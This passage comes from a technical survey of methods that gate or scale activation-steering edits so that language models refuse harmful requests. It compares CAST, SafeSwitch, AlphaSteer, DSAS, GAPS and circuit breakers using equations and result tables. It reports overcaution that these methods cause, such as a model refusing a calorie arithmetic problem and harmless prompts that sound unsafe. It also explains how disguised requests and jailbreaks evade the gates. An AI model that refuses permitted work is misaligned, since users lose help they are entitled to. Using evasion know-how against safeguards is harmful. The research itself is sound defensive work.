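Leaving the vector on raised refusals of harmless prompts by 45 to 96 percentage points, while gating it raised them by at most 6.6 points. But in six of the seven models, refusals of harmful prompts were 7 to 16 points lower with the gate than with the vector always on. Some harmful answers would occur even if the gate never missed a trigger, since Danube refused only 77% of harmful prompts with the vector always on.

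The test was fairly easy. The harmless prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless training examples, and a typical one asks for two countries that use the euro. The harmful training prompts were variations on SORRY-Bench prompts. The test had no jailbreaks or benign neighbours, which Canesse and colleagues later added when they tested CAST in *PatchBench*. The scoring was also crude. A response counted as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained a word or phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal" and "violence", so some harmful answers may have been counted as refusals.

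Even a low rate of false triggers can cause many needless refusals when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a model that refuses 90.7% of harmful requests and 2.2% of harmless ones will refuse about 24 harmless requests for every harmful one. The grid search doesn't account for this imbalance because it maximises F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

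### Combining conditions

An operator can also write rules that combine several condition vectors. Lee and colleagues made vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning by rewriting harmless instructions to fit each category. A rule such as "if hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse" switches on the refusal edit when either score passes its own threshold, and the two scores may be measured at different layers. Each added condition can catch more harmful requests but also adds false triggers.

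Subtracting the refusal vector instead of adding it makes the model more willing to answer a category of prompts. Lee and colleagues used rules that add the vector and rules that subtract it in the same model, but found that combining them could weaken the added refusals when their conditions conflicted.

Reversing the comparison negates the condition. The rule "if not health advice, then refuse" confines a model to health questions without requiring the operator to list everything it should refuse. Such rules also worked on four categories absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. They worked better when the permitted category was distinct. Confining a model to hate speech, used only as a test case, blocked other topics more reliably than confining it to legal opinions.

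### Setting a threshold for the four requests

In the toy model, let the condition vector be $(0, 1)$, the direction that measures signs of harmful intent. The score is then the second number divided by the activation's length. For the treaty question it is $1/\sqrt{2^2+1^2} = 0.45$.

| Request | Score | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 0.4$ | $\theta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | 0 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
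| Treaty question | 0.45 | Closed | Opens | Opens |
| Blunt nerve-agent demand | 0.89 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| Disguised demand | 0.37 | Closed | Closed | Opens |

A threshold of 0.5 avoids false triggers but catches only the blunt demand, which the model already refuses, so the safeguard changes no outcome. Catching the disguised demand requires a threshold below 0.37, which also opens the gate for the treaty question. A threshold of 0.4 is worse than either because it stops the treaty question and still misses the disguised demand.

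With a gated edit at $\theta = 0.3$ and a strength of 0.5, the model answers and refuses the same requests as it did with the fixed edit at that strength. But the soup recipe now keeps its original activation of (2, 0) instead of moving to (1.5, 1). The operator could double the strength to 1 without affecting the recipe, whereas the fixed edit made the model refuse it at that strength.

### Predicting whether the model will comply

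A harmful prompt needs no intervention if the model is going to refuse it anyway. The gate that Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, designed therefore uses two probes. One estimates the probability that the instruction is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. The gate multiplies them:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful}} \times p_{\text{comply}}.$$

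It opens above 0.5. An instruction that is 95% likely to be harmful, with a 50% chance of compliance, scores 0.475 and just escapes.

The two probes work best at different moments. Harmfulness depends only on the prompt, and the harmfulness probe became less accurate once the model had started writing. The compliance probe became more accurate after a few tokens, which give some indication of what the model will do next. SafeSwitch therefore runs the first probe before the answer begins and the second after three tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the combined prediction reached an F1 score of over 90%.

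When the gate opens, SafeSwitch replaces the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for the next token, instead of adding a steering vector. The new matrix is trained to produce refusals that give reasons. An earlier version of the paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), instead added the trained matrix to the original one. Each cell below gives that version's result for the original model, then with the trained matrix always on, then with the gate.

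| Model | SORRY-Bench requests answered | Harmless but alarming prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1%, 2.3%, 6.6% | 73.5%, 36.5%, 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6%, 2.8%, 11.1% | 70.5%, 40.5%, 61.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 71.8%, 2.0%, 9.0% | 74.0%, 30.0%, 54.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 80.9%, 0.8%, 7.6% | 79.0%, 2.0%, 55.5% |

The gate kept most of the safety gain and recovered over half of the lost answers to harmless prompts, but the models' answer rates on those prompts were still 9 to 23.5 percentage points lower than before the edit. Training on instructions from the test benchmarks also improved the safety results. When Han and colleagues left SORRY-Bench out of the training data for Llama's refusal matrix, the model answered 29.6% of that benchmark's requests, compared with 6.6% when it was included.

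The false triggers included questions about historical events and about crime in games and films. The probes missed some harmful requests on topics such as religious promotion, and others that were mixed with harmless requests in the same prompt.

### Reading the feed-forward outputs

Each layer of a model has an attention part, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to the activation it received. Most gates take this running total as input. In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026) argue that the total mixes too many kinds of information, and that the feed-forward output alone reflects the intent of a request more clearly, even when the wording disguises it.

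Their method, FGAS, averages the feed-forward outputs over the prompt's tokens at one layer, centres the result and reduces it to 96 dimensions. It then compares the request with the centre of 505 harmful training examples, $\mu_h$, and the centre of 505 harmless ones, $\mu_b$. The gate opens if

$$\cos(f, \mu_h) - \cos(f, \mu_b) \ge \theta.$$

Because the two training sets are the same size and the data are centred, $\mu_b = -\mu_h$, so the left side equals $2\cos(f, \mu_h)$. The chosen thresholds lay between −0.04 and 0.03, so the gate does little more than check which side of a flat boundary the request falls on. This boundary is no more elaborate than CAST's, so any advantage over CAST has to come mainly from what the gate reads and how it centres the data.

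Luo and colleagues tested both methods against five kinds of jailbreak, on XSTest (250 harmless prompts that sound unsafe), and on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Each cell gives the results without steering, with CAST and with FGAS.

| Model | Attack success | XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 33.6%, 2.4%, 2.2% | 90.0%, 78.8%, 86.0% | 89.3%, 89.0%, 89.7% |
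| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0%, 1.4%, 2.6% | 97.2%, 95.6%, 96.4% | 84.7%, 24.7%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.0%, 7.8%, 2.0% | 95.2%, 93.6%, 94.0% | 91.3%, 87.0%, 91.3% |

CAST and FGAS stopped similar shares of attacks on Phi and Gemma, but FGAS did better on Qwen. They differed most clearly on Gemma's mathematics score, which CAST lowered by 60 points. In one example, CAST made the model refuse an arithmetic problem about the calories in a bag of chips because information about food "could cause harm". With FGAS on Qwen3 8B, raising the steering strength from 0 to 3 barely changed the scores on harmless tasks, as one would expect if the gate seldom opened for them. FGAS performed worse when Luo and colleagues gave it ordinary activations instead of their chosen signal, which supports that choice.

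A gate can also choose between two edits. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes SCANS as steering toward refusal but reversing the direction for requests that look harmless. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, SCANS cut average attack success on Phi-4-mini by only 1.2 points and reduced the share of XSTest prompts that Qwen3 8B answered from 95.2% to 42.0%.

### False triggers on unfamiliar requests

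CAST damaged mathematics performance even more when Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran it on two other models in *ALTSTEER*. They used CAST's own search procedure to set the layer and threshold, which were 13 and 0.25 for Llama 3.1 8B. Many mathematics questions fell on the side of the threshold where the gate opens.

| Model | Test | Unsteered | CAST | SafeSwitch | ALTSTEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
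| Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest prompts answered | 93.6% | 87.6% | 78.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K accuracy | 74.6% | 0.4% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | XSTest prompts answered | 96.8% | 93.2% | 74.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K accuracy | 82.9% | 1.1% | 82.1% | 83.2% |

CAST did most of its damage on school mathematics, which is plainly harmless, and relatively little on prompts that sound unsafe. SafeSwitch showed the opposite pattern, so a test with only one of these kinds of prompt would have missed most of the damage from one of the gates. CAST barely affected Phi-4-mini's mathematics score in the other study, so the failure on mathematics is not inevitable. Still, an operator can't assume that a gate fitted to Alpaca instructions will stay off for other kinds of harmless prompt.

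ALTSTEER's own gate measures how closely the activation of the prompt's last token aligns with a refusal vector, averages this over all $L$ layers, and opens when the average is positive:

$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos(h_l, v_l) > 0.$$

Averaging across layers makes the gate less dependent on any one layer. On Qwen2.5, a single-layer gate opened for every request, while the averaged gate had a precision of 98.9% and caught 80.6% of harmful requests. Zero is a natural threshold for a cosine, and moving away from it hurt performance on Qwen. A threshold of −0.1 cut precision to 41.1%, and a threshold of 0.2 cut the share of harmful requests caught to 1%.

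ALTSTEER mainly aims to turn bare refusals into helpful ones, and its gate suits that purpose better than the broader one of stopping harmful answers. Kwon and colleagues built the refusal vector by contrasting harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, so the gate tends to open when the model is already inclined to refuse. SafeSwitch, by contrast, is designed for cases where the model is about to comply. On Llama, ALTSTEER raised the share of harmful requests that received a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%, but it did not increase the refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, which went from 93.5% to 92.3%. ALTSTEER's good scores on harmless requests therefore don't show that its gate would catch a jailbreak that the model fails to recognise.

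### Checking once or at every token

A gate that runs once on the prompt makes a single decision for the whole answer, so a mistake affects all of it. This is why false triggers could reduce a mathematics score almost to zero. The gate also can't react if a request that looked harmless leads to a harmful answer. If it averages over the prompt, harmless text can dilute a harmful passage. In the toy model, averaging one activation of (1, 2) with nine of (2, 0) gives (1.9, 0.2), and the score drops from 0.89 to 0.10.

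Reading only the last token avoids this averaging, although earlier text still influences that token's activation. Kwon and colleagues put a harmless, related question and its answer before each of 200 harmful prompts, and the share that opened their gate fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%. Luo and colleagues did not test attacks spread over several turns.

A gate that runs at every token can respond to the answer as it develops. *GAPS* (2026) places CAST in this group, but the version that Lee and colleagues tested checks only the prompt. Checking every token also creates more chances for error. If a gate misfires on one token in a thousand, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of at least one false trigger. A false trigger may do little harm if the edit lasts for one token, but it could spoil the rest of the answer if the gate stays open once triggered, as in CAST.

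The edit can also affect later checks, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the toy gate opens by mistake on the soup recipe and adds the refusal vector $(-1, 2)$. The activation moves to $(1, 2)$, which scores 0.89. If the next token's activation keeps this change, the gate opens again, so the first mistake leads to more.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, study such loops for traits such as toxicity, not for refusal. Their simpler gate steers whichever tokens are furthest from the desired behaviour. It has no memory, so it can't distinguish a brief lapse from a steady drift. Their other gate, CLABS, keeps a running average of recent errors. If $e_t$ is the shortfall from the target at token $t$ and $\bar e_t$ is that average, the probability of steering the token is

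$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t,$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The constants $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ set how strongly the gate reacts to the present error and to the recent ones. Here steering reduces the error that triggered it, so the loop tends to correct itself, though a gate that reacts too strongly can overshoot. Eshraghi and colleagues derive limits on the constants within which the average error settles down, assuming that activations respond linearly to steering. In their experiments every gate could steer the same share of tokens, and CLABS had its clearest advantage when that share was small.

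## Graded edits whose size and shape follow the input

A gate adds all of a vector or none of it, so a request that barely passes the threshold gets the same edit as a blunt demand for a weapon. A graded edit replaces the gate with a dose $d(h)$ that varies with the activation:

$$h' = h + d(h)\,v.$$

Most of the work in designing a graded edit goes into choosing $d$, although some methods also change which parts of $v$ they add.

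### A floor that acts only when an activation falls below it

Activation capping, the clamping method of Lu and colleagues, lies between a fixed edit and a conditioned one, because it applies one rule to all requests but acts only below the floor $\tau$. For a direction $v$ of length one, the dose is the shortfall:

$$h' = h + \max(\tau - v \cdot h,\ 0)\,v.$$

To find the direction, Lu and colleagues had models play 275 characters, such as a gamer and an oracle, and averaged the activations for each one. They subtracted the average across all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary answers. To set the floor, they measured 912,000 responses, some in character and some not, and compared the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as possible floors. The 25th gave the best balance between preventing harmful answers and preserving abilities. The average ordinary answer was also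 close to the 25th percentile, so many ordinary answers probably fall slightly below the floor and receive small corrections.

Capping was useful only when applied to several layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, in the middle to late part of each model.

Lu and colleagues tested these settings on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona likely to comply. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a 60% reduction. The layers and the floor were chosen using results on these same tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones.

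Capping can also help when nobody is attacking the model. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted away from its usual character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping prevented this. But harmless requests to write in a particular voice also move activations away from the assistant end of the axis, and none of the four ability tests focuses on fiction or role-play, where unnecessary corrections seem most likely.

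### Setting the dose from two positions

AdaSteer also calculates how far an activation is from where it should be. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, construct a refusal direction $d_R$ by subtracting the average activation of harmful prompts that the model answered, $\mu$, from the average for harmful prompts that it refused. Both groups are harmful, so the difference should reflect refusal rather than harmfulness. A prompt's position along this direction is

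$$p_R = (h - \mu) \cdot d_R.$$

Adding $\lambda d_R$ raises the position by $\lambda \lVert d_R \rVert^2$. If the model refuses whenever the position reaches some value $T$, the dose needed is

$$\lambda = \frac{T - p_R}{\lVert d_R \rVert^2},$$

which is a straight line in $p_R$. Zhao and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they steered harmful prompts at increasing strengths and recorded how much each needed before the model refused. They therefore set the refusal dose with a fitted line, $\lambda_r = w_r p_R + b_r$. They also limit how large or small the dose can be, because extreme values can make the output nonsensical.

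This rule alone has an obvious flaw. It would push every activation up to the point of refusal, including that of a soup recipe. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure a second position, $p_H$, along a direction $d_H$ that runs from harmful prompts the model answered to harmless prompts it answered. The compliance dose, $\lambda_c = w_c p_H + b_c$, grows as a request looks safer. The full edit is

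$$h' = h + \lambda_r d_R + \lambda_c v_c, \qquad v_c = d_R\,(d_R \cdot d_H).$$

$v_c$ is reversed if adding it fails to make the model more compliant. The term in brackets is a single number, so $v_c$ is a multiple of $d_R$, and both parts of the edit move the activation along the same line. The harmfulness direction affects only how far the activation moves.

The average doses for Llama 3.1 8B show how the two parts interact. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to search for jailbreak prompts, and Cipher hides requests by encoding them.

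| Prompts | Refusal dose $\lambda_r$ | Compliance dose $\lambda_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN jailbreaks | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Cipher jailbreaks | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GCG jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Everyday instructions | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Harmless prompts that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 0.08 | 0.32 |

AdaSteer steered everyday instructions toward refusal slightly more strongly than it steered GCG jailbreaks, and only the strength of its steering toward compliance distinguished the two. It therefore applies both edits to harmless requests and relies on their combined effect being harmless, whereas a closed gate would leave those requests unedited.

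Zhao and colleagues tested what each part contributes. Each cell below gives the share of jailbreaks the model resisted, the share of harmless prompts that sound alarming it answered, and how often a judge preferred its everyday answers to the original model's (50% means equal quality).

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.9%, 97.8%, 50.0% | 91.7%, 91.1%, 48.4% | 85.9%, 92.8%, 48.3% |
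| No refusal term | 39.6%, 98.6%, 50.7% | 46.0%, 96.6%, 48.8% | 56.6%, 88.7%, 50.0% |
| No compliance term | 91.6%, 74.4%, 45.7% | 92.9%, 79.6%, 36.4% | 92.1%, 90.2%, 33.1% |
| $v_c$ replaced by $-d_R$ | 92.1%, 95.2%, 47.0% | 87.4%, 90.6%, 48.1% | 91.4%, 96.6%, 46.0% |

The refusal term provides most of the protection, and the compliance term prevents most of the damage to harmless requests. Replacing $v_c$ with the reversed refusal direction made fairly little difference, as expected if the two vectors lie on the same line.

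The method needs little data to find its directions. Zhao and colleagues used 15 harmful prompts that Llama had answered, 13 that Qwen had answered and 5 that Gemma had answered. For each model, they added the same number of refused harmful prompts and the same number of answered harmless ones. They then tuned the two lines on four jailbreak templates outside the test set and on further harmless prompts. This tuning mattered most for Qwen, where jailbreaks and harmless prompts had similar positions along the harmfulness direction. Qwen's doses therefore depend more on calibration than on a clear separation between the two.

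### A matrix that maps harmless activations to zero

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, try to make the edit vanish on harmless requests. They multiply the activation by a matrix $\Delta$ and add the result:

$$h' = h + \alpha \Delta h.$$

Let the columns of $H_b$ be activations from harmless prompts and the columns of $H_m$ be activations from harmful ones. Let $R$ contain one copy of the refusal vector $r$ for each harmful prompt. The aim is a matrix with

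$$\Delta H_b = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta H_m \approx R.$$

The condition on $H_b$ means that each row of $\Delta$ must be perpendicular to every harmless activation. The vectors with this property form the null space of $H_b$. Working with $H_b$ directly is slow when there are many prompts, so Sheng and colleagues use $H_b H_b^{\top}$, whose size depends only on the length of an activation. It has the same null space because

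$$x^{\top} H_b H_b^{\top} x = \lVert H_b^{\top} x \rVert^2,$$

which is zero only if $x$ is perpendicular to every column of $H_b$. The eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^{\top}$ with eigenvalue zero therefore span the null space. If $\hat U$ holds these eigenvectors as columns, then

$$P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}$$

projects any vector onto the null space, and $P H_b = 0$. Writing $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ satisfies the condition on harmless prompts whatever $\tilde\Delta$ is.

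That leaves $\tilde\Delta$ free to deal with the harmful prompts. Sheng and colleagues choose it by regularised least squares, minimising

$$\lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert \tilde\Delta P \rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how far the edits for harmful prompts are from the refusal vector. The second penalises large entries, which might fit accidents of the training prompts. Let $X = P H_m$. Since $P P^{\top} = P$, setting the derivative to zero gives

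$$(\tilde\Delta X - R)X^{\top} + \beta \tilde\Delta P = 0,$$

and hence

$$\tilde\Delta = R X^{\top}\,(X X^{\top} + \beta P)^{+}.$$

The plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, which is necessary because $P$ erases some directions and has no ordinary inverse.

The solution is simpler than it looks. Every column of $R$ is the same vector $r$, so $R X^{\top} = N r \bar x^{\top}$, where $N$ is the number of harmful prompts and $\bar x$ is the average column of $X$. It follows that

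$$\Delta = r w^{\top}, \qquad w = N\,(X X^{\top} + \beta P)^{+}\,\bar x, \qquad \Delta h = (w \cdot h)\,r.$$

AlphaSteer always moves an activation along the refusal vector $r$, by an amount that a linear probe $w$ determines. For activations with 4,096 numbers, the matrix $\Delta$ has nearly 17 million entries, but an operator could get the same result by storing only $r$ and $w$.

In practice, the edit for harmless prompts is only approximately zero. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, more than the number of dimensions, so there may be no direction exactly perpendicular to all of them. They treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions with the largest 40% of eigenvalues contained between 95.9% and 99.3% of the squared length of new harmless activations, depending on the layer, and the remainder can still produce a small edit.

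With 2,000 harmful prompts and $\beta = 10$, fitting the matrices for Llama took 90 seconds. AlphaSteer resisted over 90% of the tested jailbreaks on each of three models, while Llama's average score on four tests with harmless prompts barely changed, from 67.1 to 67.3. Using only 3,000 harmless prompts lowered that score to 52.9, and treating 99% of the eigenvalues as zero lowered it to 42.1. Both changes leave more harmless activity inside the supposed null space.

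The harmless prompts didn't have to include every kind of task, however. After Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from them, Llama's score on GSM8K stayed at 84%, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 95% to 91%. When they replaced the linear map with a small neural network, the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that Llama answered fell from 91.2% to 63.6%, which they attribute to overfitting.

### Partial doses for the four requests

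The toy model is small enough to work through this calculation by hand. Let the soup recipe, (2, 0), be the only harmless training example and the blunt nerve-agent demand, (1, 2), the only harmful one. The null space contains the vectors perpendicular to (2, 0), which are the multiples of (0, 1). Projecting the blunt demand onto it gives (0, 2). Without the penalty, $\Delta$ must map this to the refusal vector $r = (-1, 2)$, so

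$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\,(0, 1)^{\top}.$$

The dose is half the second number, and the model still refuses when that number exceeds 1.5. The table uses a strength of $\alpha = 1$.

| Request | Before | Dose | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) | Answers |
| Treaty question | (2, 1) | 0.5 | (1.5, 2) | Refuses |
| Blunt nerve-agent demand | (1, 2) | 1 | (0, 4) | Refuses |
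| Disguised demand | (2, 0.8) | 0.4 | (1.6, 1.6) | Refuses |

The edit does not move the soup recipe at any strength, which no fixed edit can achieve. The disguised demand gets a partial edit just large enough to make the model refuse, but the treaty question, its benign neighbour, gets a larger one. The model refuses the treaty question at any strength above 0.5 and the disguised demand only above 0.875, so between those values it refuses the benign question and answers the disguised demand. A partial edit is useful if it changes the answer to a disguised request but not the answer to its benign neighbour, and no strength achieves that here.

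Adding the treaty question to the harmless training examples doesn't help either. The activations (2, 0) and (2, 1) point in different directions, so they span the whole plane. No vector except zero is perpendicular to both, so $\Delta$ becomes zero and the edit has no effect, even on harmful requests. A real model has far more dimensions, but each new kind of harmless prompt can still rule out directions that the edit might have used.

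### Scaling the dose at each token

Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), the method that Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, propose, also uses a linear probe to set the dose, but passes its score through an S-shaped function:

$$g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}}, \qquad h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h).$$

$T$ can be any existing edit. If it adds a constant vector, $T(h) = h + \alpha v$, the formula simplifies to $h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v$. The value of $g$ stays between 0 and 1, whereas AlphaSteer's dose has no upper limit and can be negative. Each edited layer has its own probe, which scores every token separately.

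Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested DSAS on toxic language, such as insults, not on requests for dangerous help. They trained each probe to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 non-toxic ones. Because they had no labels for individual tokens, they averaged the activations over each sentence, then reduced the averages to five dimensions and fitted a logistic regression. At runtime, they apply the probe to single tokens, whose activations vary more than the averages do. In Gemma 2 2B, the distance between tokens classified as clearly toxic and those classified as clearly non-toxic was 2.84 times the distance between the sentence averages. They therefore often use strengths greater than 1.

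To check whether the dose is applied to the right words, they compared it with human annotations of toxic passages in online comments. Given one toxic and one non-toxic token from toxic comments, the probes scored the toxic one higher 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random scores. The dose therefore tends to be stronger on toxic words, but it also reaches many others.

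A probe that has learned nothing useful outputs about 0.5 for every token, which turns DSAS into a fixed edit at half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail because the operator still gets ordinary steering. It is less safe for harmless requests, which lose the protection the probe was meant to provide. Even a good probe never outputs exactly zero, so DSAS edits every token at least slightly.

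As with CLABS, the edit tends to limit itself, since steering away from toxicity at one layer lowers the probes' scores at later layers.

The table below shows the comparison with AlphaSteer and other methods. It lists each method's toxicity rate at the strength that reduced toxicity most within two limits on damage to the model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, could fall by at most 3%.

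| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| Constant vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Constant vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

DSAS improved on the constant vector and beat AlphaSteer with all three models. More surprisingly, the constant vector beat AlphaSteer with two of them. The task may not suit AlphaSteer, which Sheng and colleagues designed to induce refusals and fitted with thousands of harmless prompts. If an operator has only 32 harmless prompts, their activations span at most 32 dimensions, and restricting edits to the null space of those activations protects little outside those dimensions.

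Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute AlphaSteer's weakness with small datasets to its number of parameters, which grows with the square of the activation's number of dimensions. That overstates the difference from DSAS, because AlphaSteer's fitted matrix reduces to the refusal vector and one probe. But the probe still has thousands of parameters to estimate, while DSAS fits six per layer after reducing the data to five dimensions. Adding DSAS to a constant vector slowed generation by only about 2% to 6% in tests on two Qwen models.

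### Choosing which dimensions to edit

With a constant vector, AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and DSAS all change how far an activation moves but keep it on the same line. *GAPS* (September 2026) also changes the direction of the edit, by leaving out some of the vector's entries. Its argument is that many dimensions carry no information about the unwanted behaviour, and others may already have harmless values, so editing them adds damage without any benefit. The edit is

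$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v,$$

where $g$ is the dose from an existing method such as CAST or DSAS, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and each $m$ is a list of zeros and ones.

The list $m^{\text{sep}}$ is the same for every input. It keeps a dimension only if its values differ reliably between examples of unwanted and wanted behaviour. For each dimension, GAPS estimates the probability $A$ that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. If the dimension carries no information, $A$ is ½ on average, with a standard deviation of

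$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

for $n_1$ unwanted and $n_2$ wanted examples. GAPS keeps the dimension if $A$ is more than $7\sigma_0$ from ½. With 700 examples of each kind, that means below about 0.39 or above 0.61. The strict cutoff guards against chance, since a layer has thousands of dimensions and some will look informative by accident.

The list $m^{\text{post}}(h)$ changes from token to token. GAPS fits one bell curve to each dimension's values in the unwanted examples and another to its values in the wanted ones. It edits the dimension only if the current value is more likely under the unwanted curve. If the two curves are equally wide, GAPS edits the dimension only when its current value is closer to the unwanted average.

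On Gemma 3 4B, GAPS lowered DSAS's toxicity rate from 3.52% to 0.48%; the unsteered model's rate was 6.52%. As in the DSAS study, each method ran at a strength that kept the loss of ability within a fixed limit.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with $m^{\text{sep}}$ | 2.78% | 3.20% |
| CAST with $m^{\text{post}}$ | 3.06% | 2.16% |
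| CAST with both (GAPS) | 2.14% | 2.12% |

The paper attributes most of the gain to $m^{\text{post}}$. That fits the Qwen results, but on Gemma the fixed list helped slightly more. Another experiment tested whether the methods could stop the models from mentioning everyday concepts such as football and clouds. On Gemma, CAST reduced such mentions to 65% of their original level, and adding GAPS reduced them to 49%. Using $m^{\text{post}}$ alone reduced them slightly further, to 46%.

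The two lists have only small side effects of their own. With CAST and GAPS, Gemma's average probability for the correct MMLU answer fell from 0.586 to 0.569 in the toxicity test, compared with 0.570 for CAST alone. Perplexity improved slightly, from 16.06 to 15.70.

However, GAPS evaluates each dimension separately, so it can miss a request that is suspicious only in how its dimensions combine, or one whose individual values all look fairly normal. In the toy model, suppose the edit adds the refusal vector's entry only in dimensions where the activation is closer to the blunt demand, (1, 2), than to the soup recipe, (2, 0). The disguised demand, at (2, 0.8), is closer to the recipe in both dimensions, so it receives no edit.

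## Training a model to reroute harmful representations

Gated and graded edits leave a model's weights alone and compute a change while the model is answering. Circuit breakers instead change the weights during training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model so that its activations, or representations, leave their usual course when it starts to produce harmful content and otherwise stay as they were. The finished model uses the same weights for every request, with no gate, added vector or extra computation. KL-then-steer also uses training to make an effect depend on the request, but the operator still has to add a steering vector.

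Zou and colleagues reasoned that attackers can word a request in many ways, but the model has to represent the harmful content to write it. In the toy model, the disguised demand at (2, 0.8) is hard to tell apart from the treaty question at (2, 1). But if the model begins to write the nerve-agent recipe, its activations should move toward (1, 2) however the attacker worded the prompt, while answering the treaty question should not move them there. Rerouting can use this difference, unlike a gate that reads only the prompt, but the harmful answer may already have begun when rerouting takes effect.

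### Two datasets and two losses

Representation Rerouting, the main version of the method, needs two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored model. They dropped examples that closely matched the requests in their tests. The retain set contains examples on which the model should not change, including ordinary conversations and the prompts from XSTest.

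A model that already refuses needs different training data, because a harmful request mostly produces refusal activations. For Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues removed harmful requests from the circuit breaker set and kept the answers, so that the model processed harmful text without refusing first. They also added refusals to the retain set. Leaving out those refusals lowered average attack success from 2.5% to 0.6%, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 7.7.

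Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Let $h_s$ and $h_r$ be the original's activations on a harmful example and a retained one, and let $h_s'$ and $h_r'$ be the new model's activations on the same text. The two losses are

$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_s, h_s')\big), \qquad L_r = \lVert h_r - h_r' \rVert.$$

$L_s$ is 1 when the new activation points the same way as the old one and 0 when the two are perpendicular. The maximum keeps $L_s$ at 0 for larger angles, so it doesn't push the activation past perpendicular. $L_r$ is a distance, so it penalises any change to a retained example's activation.

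Many directions meet the requirement of being perpendicular. For the blunt demand at (1, 2), both (2, −1) and (−2, 1) do. An activation with 4,096 numbers has 4,095 dimensions of perpendicular directions, and $L_s$ is no lower for the ones that lead to a refusal. Zou and colleagues also tried random target directions, but on Llama, training with these either failed or gave weaker protection. They suggested using a refusal direction as the target and left that to later work.

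At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r.$$

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on the two losses. The two models start out identical, so there is nothing for $L_r$ to correct until rerouting changes the representations of the retained examples.

Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20. They trained low-rank adapters (small matrices added to the frozen weights) in layers 0 to 20. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one GPU.

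### When rerouting happens mid-answer

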